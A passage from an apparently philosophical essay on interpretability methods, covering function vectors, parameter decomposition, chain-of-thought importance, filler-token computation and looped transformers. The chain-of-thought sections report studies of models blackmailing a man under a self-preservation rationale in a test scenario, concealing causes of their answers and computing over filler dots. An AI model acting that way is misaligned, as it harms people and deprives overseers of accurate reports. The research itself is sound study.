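2. They ran the model on prompts with shuffled answers, which demonstrate nothing, and replaced the head's output with this average.
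3. They measured how much the replacement raised the probability of the right answer, and averaged the result over many tasks.
4. They kept the heads with the largest effects and added up their average outputs for one task.

The sum is the *function vector* for that task. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, it came from 10 of the 448 heads. The researchers then added it to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way through the model. These are the average accuracies on six tasks, counting only queries that the model answered correctly when it had ten real examples:

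| Model | Prompt | Without the vector | With the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | No examples | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-J | Shuffled examples | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | No examples | 8.2% | 83.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | Shuffled examples | 52.3% | 96.5% |

The vector also worked in prompts quite unlike the original ones. Across 20 other layouts with no examples, it raised GPT-J's accuracy from about 6% to 40%. In the prompt "When I think of x, I usually", with a word in place of x, the antonym vector led the model to produce the opposite word within five tokens in 61% of cases, compared with none without it. Adding a vector in the late layers had much less effect, which suggests that later layers have to act on the vector and that it doesn't contain the answer itself.

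So a state that exists at one token position for part of one run can have a fairly stable effect. Hendel's experiment is clearer evidence of this than the function vector experiment, because it patches in a state that a model actually computed. In an ordinary run, GPT-J's ten heads write their outputs at several layers, and each output varies with the prompt. The function vector combines their average outputs and adds them all at once, so it may not match anything in an ordinary run. It shows what these heads can do together, but that isn't enough to meet Craver and colleagues' matching requirement.

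### The limits of task vectors

Later work found cases where the relation fails. Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, studied where in the prompt a transferable state forms. Their prompts contained questions and answers, each introduced by a letter and a colon. In Gemma 3 models, patching the state from the colon just before the answer into a run without examples could set up the task there. For most tasks, states from the other formatting tokens, such as the question's colon, restored almost no accuracy when patched into the same place in the new run. Yet a linear probe on nearly any of these tokens could identify which of 14 tasks the prompt demonstrated.

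Li and colleagues describe the lasting signal as inert and the brief one as active, which looks like the difference between c and a. But their experiment doesn't show that the lasting signal is inert. They used patching to test whether a state from one of these tokens is sufficient to set up the task elsewhere, not whether the original run would fail without it. The final colon has to get its information about the examples from earlier tokens, and those with a decodable signal may be among its sources. Li and colleagues also found that patching the state from a question's colon onto the final colon could partly restore the task, and they acknowledge that the two kinds of signal overlap.

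The brief state also has limits. For two tasks involving counting, vectors from prompts with 32 examples recovered less than half of the accuracy the models had with those examples. When an answer had to combine several tasks, the patch usually supported only the first.

Prompt format matters more than the 2023 experiments suggested. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) compared function vectors for seven relations, such as antonyms and plurals, in four models. They took the vectors from open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions. For the same relation, the open-ended and multiple-choice vectors were nearly orthogonal.

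They then looked for heads whose outputs are similar whenever two prompts involve the same relation, even if the prompts have different formats. They call the sum of these heads' outputs a concept vector. The two kinds of vector come from different heads, with no overlap between the top five for each in any of the models.

To compare their effects, the researchers wrote prompts that mix examples of antonyms with examples of translation into French. For the query "salty", Llama 3.1 70B normally gives a 49% probability to the start of the French translation and 2% to "sweet". Adding a vector for antonyms raised the probability of these tokens the most:

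| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | "sweet", by 56 points | "sweet", by 49 points |
| Open-ended French | "su", by 31 points | "sweet", by 54 points |
| Multiple choice | an opening bracket, by 53 points | "sweet", by 35 points |

"Su" is presumably the start of *sucré*, French for "sweet", and the multiple-choice prompts put a bracket before each answer. So the function vectors had carried over their original language or layout along with the task. This is one illustrative query, but across the paper's tests the concept vectors had more consistent effects when the format changed, and the function vectors had larger effects when it stayed the same.

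Whether concept vectors or function vectors have the more stable relation to behaviour depends on whether we vary the format or remove the examples. Concept vectors have almost no effect in a prompt without examples, where function vectors work well. Concept vectors seem to strengthen a relation that the prompt already contains, so their effect depends on a background condition that function vectors don't need. A pattern can therefore stay much the same across contexts and still have an effect in only some of them.

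The change in the function vector also doesn't show that its mechanism changes, because the heads can keep their role while the vector they write changes with the prompt. When Opiełka and colleagues patched heads between formats, they again found the heads that make up function vectors. *Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that the useful heads stay within a consistent range across languages, and that vectors from one language can help with another, though they don't fully replace examples.

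This may be because of how the vector forms. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that the vector is a linear combination of the examples in the prompt, but concedes that the mechanism remains poorly understood. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) supports a similar account with interventions on simple mapping tasks. The vector was close to a sum of contributions from the individual examples, with more weight on those that made the task clear. The examples in a prompt usually all share a format, so a sum of this kind should contain the format as well as the task.

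### Are activations parts, or what the parts do?

A function vector disappears at the end of the run, but the weights that produced it remain. Perhaps, then, the weights are the parts of the mechanism, and activations are only what those parts do.

The definition of Machamer, Darden and Craver seems to favour this view, because it separates entities from activities. A heart is part of the body, and a heartbeat is something the heart does. A comparison with software also seems to support the view. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2026) quotes the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, who likens a network's parameters to a compiled program and its architecture to the machine that runs it. We wouldn't normally count a variable's value during one run as part of the program.

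Knowing which weights to change also helps us repair a network permanently, because an edited weight affects every run that uses it, while a patched activation affects only one run.

Rabiza nevertheless lists activation patterns among a network's functionally relevant components, alongside neurons, layers and circuits. On this account, the entities in a network are the vehicles of its computation, and the activities are the operations performed on them. The vehicles needn't be any particular kind of physical thing. This fits the toy network, where the number in slot a is an entity and step 2's doubling of it is an activity.

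Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, are even more permissive. They look for "robust patterns" that underlie or maintain a system's behaviour and matter to the person who wants the explanation. These patterns can be spread over many units, as circuits are, or occupy a subspace of the activations. A researcher doesn't have to start with the parts the programmers named.

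One of their examples shows why an explanation may need both weights and activations. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. Researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. CLIP has this weakness because its weights make these neurons respond to both. But the weights were the same before anyone attached the label, so an explanation of why the answer changed must include the activations that the label produced.

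Craver's test treats weights and activations differently. Changing a weight can change the output, but running the network doesn't change the weight. Weights therefore pass the test in only one direction, like the bottom bracket of the bicycle. Both can still count as components because they take part in what happens between input and output. Activations can pass in both directions, so if anything, it is easier to show that an activation is a component than that a weight is.

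The boundary between weights and activations is also less sharp than the comparison with software suggests. Hendel and colleagues call θ a parameter of the function that the later layers compute. It determines what those layers do with the query, as a weight might, but the model computes it from the prompt. An activation can therefore set the rule for a later step as well as supply the data.

An explanation needs the weights to show why one state leads to another and the activations to show which states occurred. This is true even if we call one of them the parts and the other the activities. Someone who wants an explanation purely in terms of weights still has to say which weights mattered for a given input, and that depends on the activations those weights received.

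### Splitting the weights into pieces

Parameter decomposition is an attempt to identify the weights that matter. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026), from the company Goodfire, applied it to a whole language model. Two earlier versions, APD and SPD, introduced most of the ideas but were applied mainly to toy models.

A weight matrix can contain several pieces of machinery that work on different inputs. Consider one that turns the numbers (p, q) into (2p, 3q). We can split it into a piece that reads p and writes 2p, and another that reads q and writes 3q. On the input (1, 0), the piece that reads q receives 0, so we can remove it without changing the result. For larger matrices, the general form is

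W = U_1 V_1ᵀ + U_2 V_2ᵀ + … + Δ

Each product U_c V_cᵀ is a *subcomponent*. It measures how much of the direction V_c an activation contains and writes that amount of the direction U_c. The remainder Δ is whatever the subcomponents fail to capture, and training keeps it small. The method works roughly like this:

1. Split every weight matrix into subcomponents.
2. Use a second network, which receives the model's activations, to give each subcomponent an importance g between 0 and 1 at each token position.
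3. Multiply each subcomponent by a factor between g and 1. A subcomponent with g = 1 stays as it is, while one with g = 0 may be removed, weakened or left alone.
4. Run the model with these altered weights and compare its output with the original.
5. Adjust the subcomponents and the importance estimates to keep the outputs close with as little total importance as possible, and repeat.

An additional penalty applies to subcomponents that matter on many inputs, which encourages the method to separate machinery that does unrelated jobs.

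The factors in step 3 are chosen partly at random and partly adversarially, by searching for the combination that damages the output most. The goal is for the model to keep working when any combination of unimportant subcomponents is removed, not just when all of them are. Braun and colleagues explain why with an absurd decomposition that has a separate piece for every input in the training data. Each piece produces the right output for its own input and counts as unimportant for all others. If we always removed every unimportant piece, this decomposition would look perfect, even though it is a lookup table unrelated to how the model works. But if some of the unimportant pieces stay on, the pieces interfere with one another and the decomposition fails.

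This rule sometimes conflicts with the earlier verdicts on the toy network. In the version where an eraser computes 3x from the input and cancels c, removing only the eraser or only c changes the output. The rule therefore counts the weights behind both as important, although together they contribute nothing to the doubling. In the overdetermined version, where a and d both hold x, marking the weights that write a as important is enough, because the output then survives any change to d. The pressure to keep total importance low favours leaving d out, even though it was also a cause of the output.

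### What Goodfire found in a small model

Braun and colleagues trained a four-layer model with 67 million parameters and split 24 of its weight matrices into 38,912 subcomponents. About 10,000 of these ever had a noticeable effect, and the model needed only 205 on average at each token position. The method didn't use more subcomponents when given more, whereas comparable methods based on activations kept dividing their features into narrower ones.

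The reconstruction was good but not exact. The original model had a prediction error (cross-entropy) of 2.71 on new text. With every subcomponent switched on and the remainder left out, the error was 2.72. It rose to 2.84 with random factors and 2.99 with the importances themselves as the factors. These differences are larger than they look, since the original model had already reached 2.99 after about 9% of its training.

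The method did less well on the adversarial test. The divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for a damaging combination, 25 after 160 steps, and 40 after 320. The method had therefore labelled many subcomponents as unimportant even though removing the wrong combination of them can do great damage.

A single sentence shows how much this affects an explanation. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The researchers looked for the subcomponents behind this prediction in two ways:

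| How they chose the subcomponents | Number kept | Probability of "her" with the rest removed | Probability under an adversarial selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the rest together | 6 | 0.895 | below 0.0005 |
| Allowing for adversarial selections | 150 | 1.000 | 0.443 |

The six subcomponents form two easily understood paths. One carries the information that "princess" is female to the position of "lost", and the other uses the verb "lost" to predict a pronoun such as "her". But with these six alone, the model is more confident than the full model is. According to Braun and colleagues, the six leave out machinery that supports other predictions, so they can't explain why the probability was 0.586 rather than 0.895.

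The 150 may not all have contributed to the ordinary prediction. An adversarial selection weakens some weights and leaves others intact in combinations that no ordinary run produces, so it can create activations that the model never otherwise has. Braun and colleagues recognise that if the test is too strict, the adversary can exploit random interference from mechanisms the model isn't using, and they don't yet know how strict it should be. The six subcomponents reasonably explain why the model favoured "her", while the longer list also reflects how the model would respond to unusual damage.

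Their results also show how much the role of a weight depends on transient activations. One subcomponent in the second layer, which helps to form attention queries, responds strongly to most linking verbs, such as "is" and "seems". Yet it usually affects the output only after words like "it" and "there", as in "there is". Without one of those words, no key matches the query it helps to form. The weights are the same in both cases and the response to the verb is similar, but other activations determine whether that response affects the output.

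Braun and colleagues tested whether the method is useful in practice by editing one subcomponent that is active at the start of emoticons. They changed what it writes so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces. The edit worked, with some side effects elsewhere. A conventional approach, training a small set of added weights, had smaller side effects on both of their measures when it used 947 examples, but larger ones on general text when it used only 10. The researchers also say they chose a favourable case. The experiment shows that editing a subcomponent can be useful, but not that it is the best way to edit a model.

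### Small numerical differences between runs

Rabiza writes that, under stable and consistent conditions, a network shows the deterministic regularity of a genuine mechanism. In practice, those conditions have to include the order in which the computer adds numbers, because a different order can change the activations even when the weights and prompt are fixed.

Computers store most numbers with limited precision and round after each operation, so the order of addition can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. Real systems keep more digits, but they split large sums among many processors, and the split can depend on how many other prompts they are handling. The same prompt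 can therefore produce slightly different activations on different runs, even when the program always picks the most probable token.

Whether these differences matter depends on how close the decision was. Let s₁ and s₂ be the scores of the two leading tokens. If rounding changes each score by at most ε, the order of the two tokens cannot change as long as

s₁ − s₂ > 2ε

If two tokens have scores of 10 and 9 and ε is 0.01, rounding doesn't change which token comes first, so an explanation of the choice can ignore it. But if the scores are 10 and 9.995, rounding can reverse the order, which may change the rest of the answer. The same reasoning applies inside the network wherever a later step responds differently on either side of a threshold.

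Suppose "big" and "large" have nearly equal scores, and rounding error leads one run to output "big" and another "large". The rounding error explains why the first run produced "big" rather than "large". In Woodward's terms its effect is fragile, since it would vanish if the scores were slightly further apart, but it was still a cause of that output. It doesn't explain why both words scored higher than all others. The states that gave them high scores explain that, and those states will probably be nearly the same in both runs.

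When an experimenter patches a state and the output changes slightly, either the patch or rounding may have caused the change. Repeating the unpatched run several times under the same conditions shows how much the output varies without the patch. If unpatched runs differ by 0.05, a shift of 0.02 in the score is weak evidence that the patch had an effect. If they differ by only 0.0001, the effect of the patch is small but real, and whether to include it depends on how precisely we want to explain the output.

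## Which intermediate steps count when a computation spans many tokens?

A rounding error that changes the model's next word from "big" to "large" can affect everything the model writes afterwards. A long answer takes hundreds or thousands of forward passes, and some of the internal states that influence its last word may have been computed in much earlier passes.

### How a state outlasts its own token

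One of the two ways a language model carries its work from one token to the next is through the text, since each pass reads the token that the previous pass produced. With a vocabulary of 129,000 tokens, that token conveys at most about 17 bits. Nothing else in the final residual stream reaches the next pass directly.

Information also passes between tokens through the cache of keys and values, which holds far more than the text does. *Thinking Machines* (Asperti, Naibo and Sacerdoti Coen, 2026), a review of mathematical reasoning in language models, contrasts transformers, which spread their state across the tokens, with LSTMs, an older kind of network that keeps one evolving state.

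Layer 41 computes its cached keys and values from the residual stream after layer 40. If layer 40 computes a result at one token, only layer 41 and the layers above it can read that result from the cache at later tokens. When a calculation needs more layers than remain, the model has to write the intermediate result as text, because it processes written tokens from the first layer.

We can spread the toy network over two tokens to show how an erased state acts later. At the first token, step 1 writes a = x, the network saves a copy k in its cache, and step 3 erases a. The network then prints a dot, whatever x is. At the second token, step 2 reads k and writes b = 2k, so the output is 2x. These are the outputs for x = 1:

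| Intervention at the first token | Output at the second token |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| Replace the dot with a comma | 2 |
| Set a to 0 before the network copies it | 0 |
| Set a to 0 after the network copies it | 2 |
| Set k to 0 | 0 |

Neither the printed text nor the final stream at the first token contains x. But an explanation of the second token's output has to include the value of a at the first token, because the network copied that value before it was lost.

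### Three questions about a written step

Many models write out a series of steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Suppose someone asks for the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon, and the model writes "Tungsten is 74. Carbon is 6. The sum is 80." We can ask three things about the first sentence, and each needs its own intervention:

| Question | Intervention | Result that supports a yes |
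|---|---|---|
| Does its text affect the answer? | Remove the sentence and let the model continue | The model answers 80 less often |
| Is its stated content what affects the answer? | Change 74 to 73, in the text or in the internal states at that number | The answer becomes 79 |
| Does it report the internal computation? | Change something that affects the answer, such as a hint in the prompt | The text mentions the hint whenever it changes the answer |

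The answers can differ. The sentence might help only because its tokens give the model more positions to compute at, in which case removing it would hurt performance but changing 74 to 73 would not. Or the model might have worked out 80 while reading the question and written the steps afterwards. The sentence would then be true of tungsten but misleading about how the model reached its answer. The hint test can reveal an omission, but passing it doesn't confirm that the rest of the text describes the computation accurately.

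### Which sentences change the answer

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measured how much each sentence of a chain of thought affects the final answer. They used DeepSeek R1-Distill Qwen-14B on ten hard mathematics problems that it solves 25–75% of the time. For each problem they took one correct and one incorrect chain, with 144 sentences on average. For a sentence S, the method works like this:

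1. Keep the text before S and let the model continue to an answer 100 times. Each continuation starts with some new sentence T in place of S.
2. Keep the text up to and including S and let the model continue 100 times.
3. From the first set, drop the continuations in which T means much the same as S.
4. Compare the final answers in the two sets.

The importance of S is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them:

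importance(S) = D(answers without S ‖ answers with S)

For example, suppose the model answers "19" in 40% of runs without the sentence and in 90% with it, and answers "20" in the rest. The sentence's importance is then 0.4 log(0.4/0.9) + 0.6 log(0.6/0.1), or about 0.75. The measure doesn't reflect whether the answers get better or worse, so a sentence that leads the model to a wrong answer can score as high as one that corrects it.

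Sentences that made a plan, or that expressed doubt and went back over earlier work, mattered more than sentences that recalled facts or calculated. In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It began by multiplying five digits by four, which gives 20 but overlooks a leading zero. Its chance of reaching the correct answer fell until the thirteenth sentence, where it decided to convert the number to decimal first. That chance then rose sharply, and the model eventually correctly answered 19.

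An older method stops the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately. Calculations have the largest effects on that measure, while the plan in the thirteenth sentence seems unimportant because the model hasn't yet carried it out. Resampling includes the calculations that follow in the plan's effect. It also gives a low score to a calculation that the model would have done later anyway, much as removing a state with a backup has little effect. A low score therefore doesn't mean that the sentence did nothing in the run where it occurred.

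To study the cache rather than the text, Bogdan and colleagues blocked all later attention to a sentence and measured how the predictions for each later sentence changed. The results agreed only loosely with resampling (an average rank correlation of 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart). Some disagreement is expected, because blocking attention measures one sentence's direct effect on another while the rest of the text stays the same, whereas resampling includes every change that follows. Blocking also puts the model in a condition that never occurs in ordinary runs.

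In a follow-up, *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) addressed the problem that a model may write an idea again a few lines after someone removes it. They resampled until the idea stayed absent for the rest of the chain, then compared the answers to measure its importance. They applied this to a test scenario in which models sometimes blackmail a man by threatening to expose his affair. Declarations such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" disappeared after about one to four rounds of resampling, and removing them changed the decision very little (a divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003). Sentences that planned the blackmail mattered more. Someone who read only the text could easily take self-preservation for the main cause.

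The effect of an intervention also depends on where the inserted text comes from. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences that expressed doubt, ethical concerns or other options. Sentences that were handwritten or taken from other chains of thought had effects close to zero. When the researchers instead chose sentences that the model itself produced at that point, some kinds reduced blackmail by up to 100%. This fits the matching requirement of Craver and colleagues, under which an intervention is most informative when it produces something that could occur in an ordinary run.

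### Does the stated content do the work?

Resampling replaces a whole sentence, so it can't show which part of the sentence mattered. The method in *Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) has a similar limitation. It overwrites the internal states at the reasoning tokens with states from a run without written reasoning, then measures how much less likely the answer becomes. A large drop in that probability shows that the answer depends on those states, but not which part of them matters.

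Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, gave every intervention a predicted result. They gave Qwen3-4B a list of invented facts, such as "The r of X is Y", and asked it to follow a chain of two to six of them, writing down each name it reached. For each step they built a second prompt with one fact changed, so that the step led to a different name and the chain to a different, known answer. Then, in the original run, they either edited the step's name in the text or left the text alone and copied in the residual stream that the model had computed at the other name.

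The text edit produced the predicted answer in 88.2% of cases, the patch at layer 8 in 76.9%, and patches at random positions in 11.3%. So the stated content usually affects the answer in this task. When Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane matched the cases, only the text edit succeeded in 111 and only the patch in 14. They conclude that text editing overstates how much the internal computation relies on written steps.

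Part of the gap may come from the patch instead. Replacing the stream after layer 8 leaves the keys and values of the first eight layers unchanged, so attention at later tokens can still retrieve the original name from them. A failed patch therefore doesn't show that the model didn't use the step. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane acknowledge that the edit appears in the model's text but the patch does not, and that names of different lengths make the patch incomplete.

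The results were more worrying for a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, where patches succeeded in 68% of cases with two-step chains but only 30% with six-step chains. The success rate for text edits stayed 9 to 19 points higher. In the larger model, the patch success rate hardly changed with chain length. Two models aren't enough to show a trend with size, but the comparison shows that the same kind of written step can contribute more to the computation in one model than in another.

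### What models leave out

A model's reasoning can determine its answer without the model mentioning this afterwards. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked three models for 50 kinds of list, each with one item that the models almost always included, such as Einstein among the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century. The researchers then inserted a first-person sentence into the model's reasoning that told it to avoid that item, giving either an extreme reason (hatred of humans) or a plausible one (pseudo-scientific groups had used Einstein's name). Afterwards they asked the model why it hadn't mentioned the item.

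| Model | Extreme reason: item still listed | Extreme reason: model disclosed it | Plausible reason: item still listed | Plausible reason: model disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.4% | 5.1% | 43.6% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.1% | 17.9% | 7.1% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.8% | 1.0% | 13.9% | 14.2% |

Without the insertion, the item appeared in more than 99% of lists, so the inserted text clearly affected the answer. When asked, the models often gave an unrelated reason, such as wanting to include a variety of fields. The disclosure rates are probably somewhat too low, because Hao and colleagues asked the question after every run with an insertion, even when the model had still listed the item.

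In this experiment, the written reasoning contained the cause, but the later explanation left it out. Other tests put a hint in the prompt and, when the hint changes the answer, check whether the reasoning mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites earlier results in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints as little as 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

A hint can affect a model's answer through its chain of thought even when the chain never mentions the hint. Macar and colleagues told a model that a professor favoured a certain wrong answer, and collected 40 chains of thought that reached this answer without mentioning the professor. They then gave the model the same question without the hint, copied in progressively longer parts of each chain, and let the model finish. The more sentences they copied, the more often it gave the professor's answer, usually without a sudden jump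 at any one sentence. The hint also reduced by 30% how often the model wrote "Wait", a word that often introduces a correction. The sentences in these chains belong in a causal explanation of the answer even though they give an incomplete account of it.

### Computing over dots

If cached states can carry work forward, a model may not need meaningful text. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, tested this by giving small transformers a problem called 3SUM. The model receives a list of short digit strings and must decide whether any three of them add up to a multiple of ten in every digit position. In the list 05, 75, 22, 13, the last three do, because 7 + 2 + 1 = 10 and 5 + 2 + 3 = 10.

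Dots between the list and the answer can help because the work divides into independent parts. At each dot, one layer can add a different pair of strings from the list, and the next layer can search for a third string that completes the sum. At the answer token, the network then checks whether the search succeeded at any dot. A list of 12 strings has 66 pairs, and the network can test them all in parallel.

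With lists of 12, a four-layer model with 34 million parameters was 100% accurate with dots but only 66% accurate without them, which is close to chance. To check that the model was using the dots, Pfau and colleagues retrained only its last attention layer to answer with fewer of them. Accuracy rose with the number of dots and reached 98% with about 60% of the dots.

The models learned this only when their training mixed examples that wrote out the pairwise sums with examples that had dots in their place. Models trained only on examples with dots did no better than those that answered immediately. Examples with written-out steps also didn't help when each step depended on the result of the previous one.

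That failure is partly a learning problem, but dots also have a structural limit. A dot is the same token whatever the model has computed, so it can't carry a result back to the bottom layers. Pfau and colleagues note that a transformer using dots can still solve only problems in TC⁰, a class solvable by circuits of fixed depth, whereas a long enough written chain of thought can let it solve problems outside that class.

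In 2024 this looked like a property of specially trained models, because Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 had gained nothing from filler. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, found gains in much larger models without any training for it, although the prompts contained five worked examples with filler. These are some of their results:

| Task | Model | Accuracy without filler | Accuracy with filler |
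|---|---|---|---|
| Recall a number and add to it | DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 72% |
| Recall two numbers and add them | DeepSeek V3 | 21% | 24% |
| Recall two numbers and add them | Kimi K2 | 27% | 36% |
| Solve a chain of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 31% | 61% |
| Solve a chain of equations | Kimi K2 | 18% | 36% |

Brauer and colleagues then copied the cached keys and values at the dots from one run into another. In the first task, they paired questions that added the same number to different recalled facts. Copying the cache at 100 dots moved the answer to the other question from about 96th to about 11th in the model's ranking, and the model gave that answer 13% of the time. In the chain of equations, the model gave the other question's answer only 6.4% of the time. These rates don't measure how much of the computation happened at the dots, because the model could still read its original question.

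A further test showed that different dots had different functions or, in the toy network's terms, that each dot had its own k. In the task with two recalled numbers, the logit lens displayed the first number mainly at 12 positions. Copying only those positions produced 93% of the effect of copying the whole region, while copying the other 41 had little effect.

The model solves some of these chains of equations in a single pass, even though each equation depends on the one before. It works through the quantities from lower layers to higher ones, and the readouts showed the same order when it used dots. The extra positions seem to make the same short calculation more reliable rather than allow a longer one, so the result need not conflict with the structural limit.

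The effect also occurs outside trained toy tasks, but unevenly. Qwen 3 480B improved slightly on a task about the letters of names and not at all on addition. Filler before the question didn't help any of the models, presumably because they couldn't yet compute anything relevant to it. All the tasks had clear intermediate answers, so we can't infer from these results how often a model does hidden computation of this kind during an ordinary chain of thought.

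### Feeding a state back as input

Some models can return a result to their bottom layers without writing a word. In a method called Coconut, the model takes its last hidden state at one position and uses it as the input at the next, where the embedding of a written token would normally go. Researchers call such a state a continuous thought. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, write the step as

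e_next = g(h)

where h is the hidden state, e_next is the next input, and g either leaves h unchanged or applies a learned map. After a set number of these steps, the model goes back to writing tokens. Coconut's training gradually replaces written steps with continuous thoughts. A second method, CODI, trains a model with continuous thoughts to match the hidden states of one that writes its reasoning, as *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) explains.

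A vector can hold more than one word, so researchers have suggested that a continuous thought keeps several possible next steps open, like a search that follows many branches at once. They supported this by decoding candidate steps from the thoughts. Aswal and colleagues found similar patterns in a control model that used fixed, learned tokens instead of feeding its states back, so the patterns don't show that the feedback produces a search.

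They also removed the thoughts altogether. The models were versions of GPT-2 small, trained separately to follow links in a graph and to solve arithmetic problems in words:

| Model | Graph, with thoughts | Graph, without | Arithmetic, with thoughts | Arithmetic, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Control with no feedback | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |
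| Coconut with a changed training order | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |

On graph tasks, Coconut and CODI did about as well without their continuous thoughts. On arithmetic, both did much worse without them, though the Coconut model with a changed training order did better. The drop in accuracy isn't conclusive alone, because removing the thoughts gives a model a format it may never have trained on. But patching gave consistent results: inserting the activations from all the thought positions into a run with a different prompt recovered much of the original output on arithmetic in both Coconut and CODI, and almost none on graphs. Whether continuous thoughts play the role attributed to them seems to depend on the task and the training, even for one method.

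Tests that replace the thoughts instead of removing them have produced stronger claims. In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) swapped reasoning between unrelated multiple-choice questions. Swapping written reasoning lowered the accuracy of Llama 3 8B from 62.8% to 43.4%, but swapping Coconut's thoughts barely changed it (60.9% to 61.0%). They conclude that the thoughts are placeholders. However, they had trained the models for this kind of reasoning on a different dataset of logic problems, so the models may never have learned to use thoughts for these questions.

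*The Weight of Silence* (Kshirsagar, 2026) reports a similar result for a single model trained on chess positions. After reinforcement learning, 61% of the model's moves were legal. Replacing its thoughts with one fixed vector, or adding random noise to them, made no detectable difference. Removing them made performance slightly worse, and replacing them with zeros reduced legal moves to 9%. That drop is weak evidence about the content of the thoughts, because an input of exact zeros is unlike anything in an ordinary run. Kshirsagar argues that the thoughts mainly helped during training, by shaping the weights.

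The experiments with dots suggest that even when a position's input is a fixed vector with no information about the board, the layers above it can still attend to the board and store useful results in the cache. Replacing the fed-back vector with a fixed one therefore shows that the model doesn't need the information in that vector, but useful computation may still happen at that position. Removing the thoughts does slight harm, which fits this explanation but could also come from the unfamiliar format. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by swapping the cached states at those positions between boards while leaving the fed-back vectors unchanged, as Brauer and colleagues did with dots.

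### Repeating the same layers

Another design repeats layers before the model moves on to the next token. A looped transformer applies one block of layers f several times with the same weights, which *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) writes as

h_r = f(h_(r−1))

Here h_r is the residual stream after pass r. More passes let the model do more steps in sequence without more parameters. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) compares two such models, Ouro and Huginn. Ouro repeats all 48 of its layers four times. Huginn runs two layers once, repeats a four-layer core a variable number of times, and then runs two final layers once.

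*Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) warns that a pass updates every position at once and generally doesn't correspond to one step of the task. Decoding the states won't settle what counts as a step either, because looped models often approach a fixed point, where another pass barely changes the state, or repeat stages like those of an ordinary network, according to the survey in *Loop the Loopies!* (2026).

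A loop that approaches a fixed point can make an intervention misleading. Suppose a looped version of the toy network starts at 0 and computes

h_r = h_(r−1)/2 + x

For x = 1, four passes give 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, approaching 2. If we set the state to 0 after the first pass, the final output is 1.75, close to the original 1.875. If we set it to 0 after the third pass, the output is 1. The early state looks unimportant because each pass reads x again and can rebuild what we removed. *Beyond the Training Horizon* explains that some looped transformers also read their input again at every pass, while others read it only at the start. In a toy network that read x only at the start, later passes could not recover x after we set the state to 0.

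*Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model* (2026) describes a design in which the state is the only link between one pass and the next. This makes the state a convenient place to intervene, because later passes can't read an unpatched copy from an earlier pass's cache. We would still have to patch at several passes, since later passes may undo the effect of an early patch.

Researchers have also changed the layers of real looped models rather than their states. *From Growing to Looping* (2026) reports that swapping a single layer did considerably more damage to a model that loops its whole stack than to one that loops only the middle, on a word-prediction test and problems about assigning variables. This suggests that the fully looped model depends more on the order of its operations. The result doesn't show what any one pass contributed to an answer. Finding that out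 would require changing the state between passes while leaving the layers as they are.

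## How do explanations of networks differ from explanations of biological mechanisms?

An experimenter can change the state of a looped model between two passes with a few lines of code, then repeat the run without the change. Neuroscientists ask similar questions about short-lived activity in the brain, but have much less control over it. Better instruments would remove some of the differences between the two fields, but others come from how living tissue works and would remain.

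### What full access leaves unsolved

Kästner and Crook want researchers to study complex AI systems as biologists study organisms. Although biologists still can't explain how the brain works after decades of effort, Kästner and Crook give three reasons to be more optimistic about networks. The people who build a network know its architecture, training data and learned weights. Researchers can run any experiment they can think of, as precisely as they like, and observe all of its effects. They can also build networks that are easier to study.

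Researchers have tested an explanation of a neural network in a way that would be very hard to match in a brain. They had found neurons that detect curves in InceptionV1, a network that classifies images, and traced how earlier neurons combine simple edges into lines and then into curves. The circuit has about 50,000 parameters. To check their account, they set the weights of another network by hand to work as they had described, and showed both networks the same images. The handmade detectors responded much like the trained ones.

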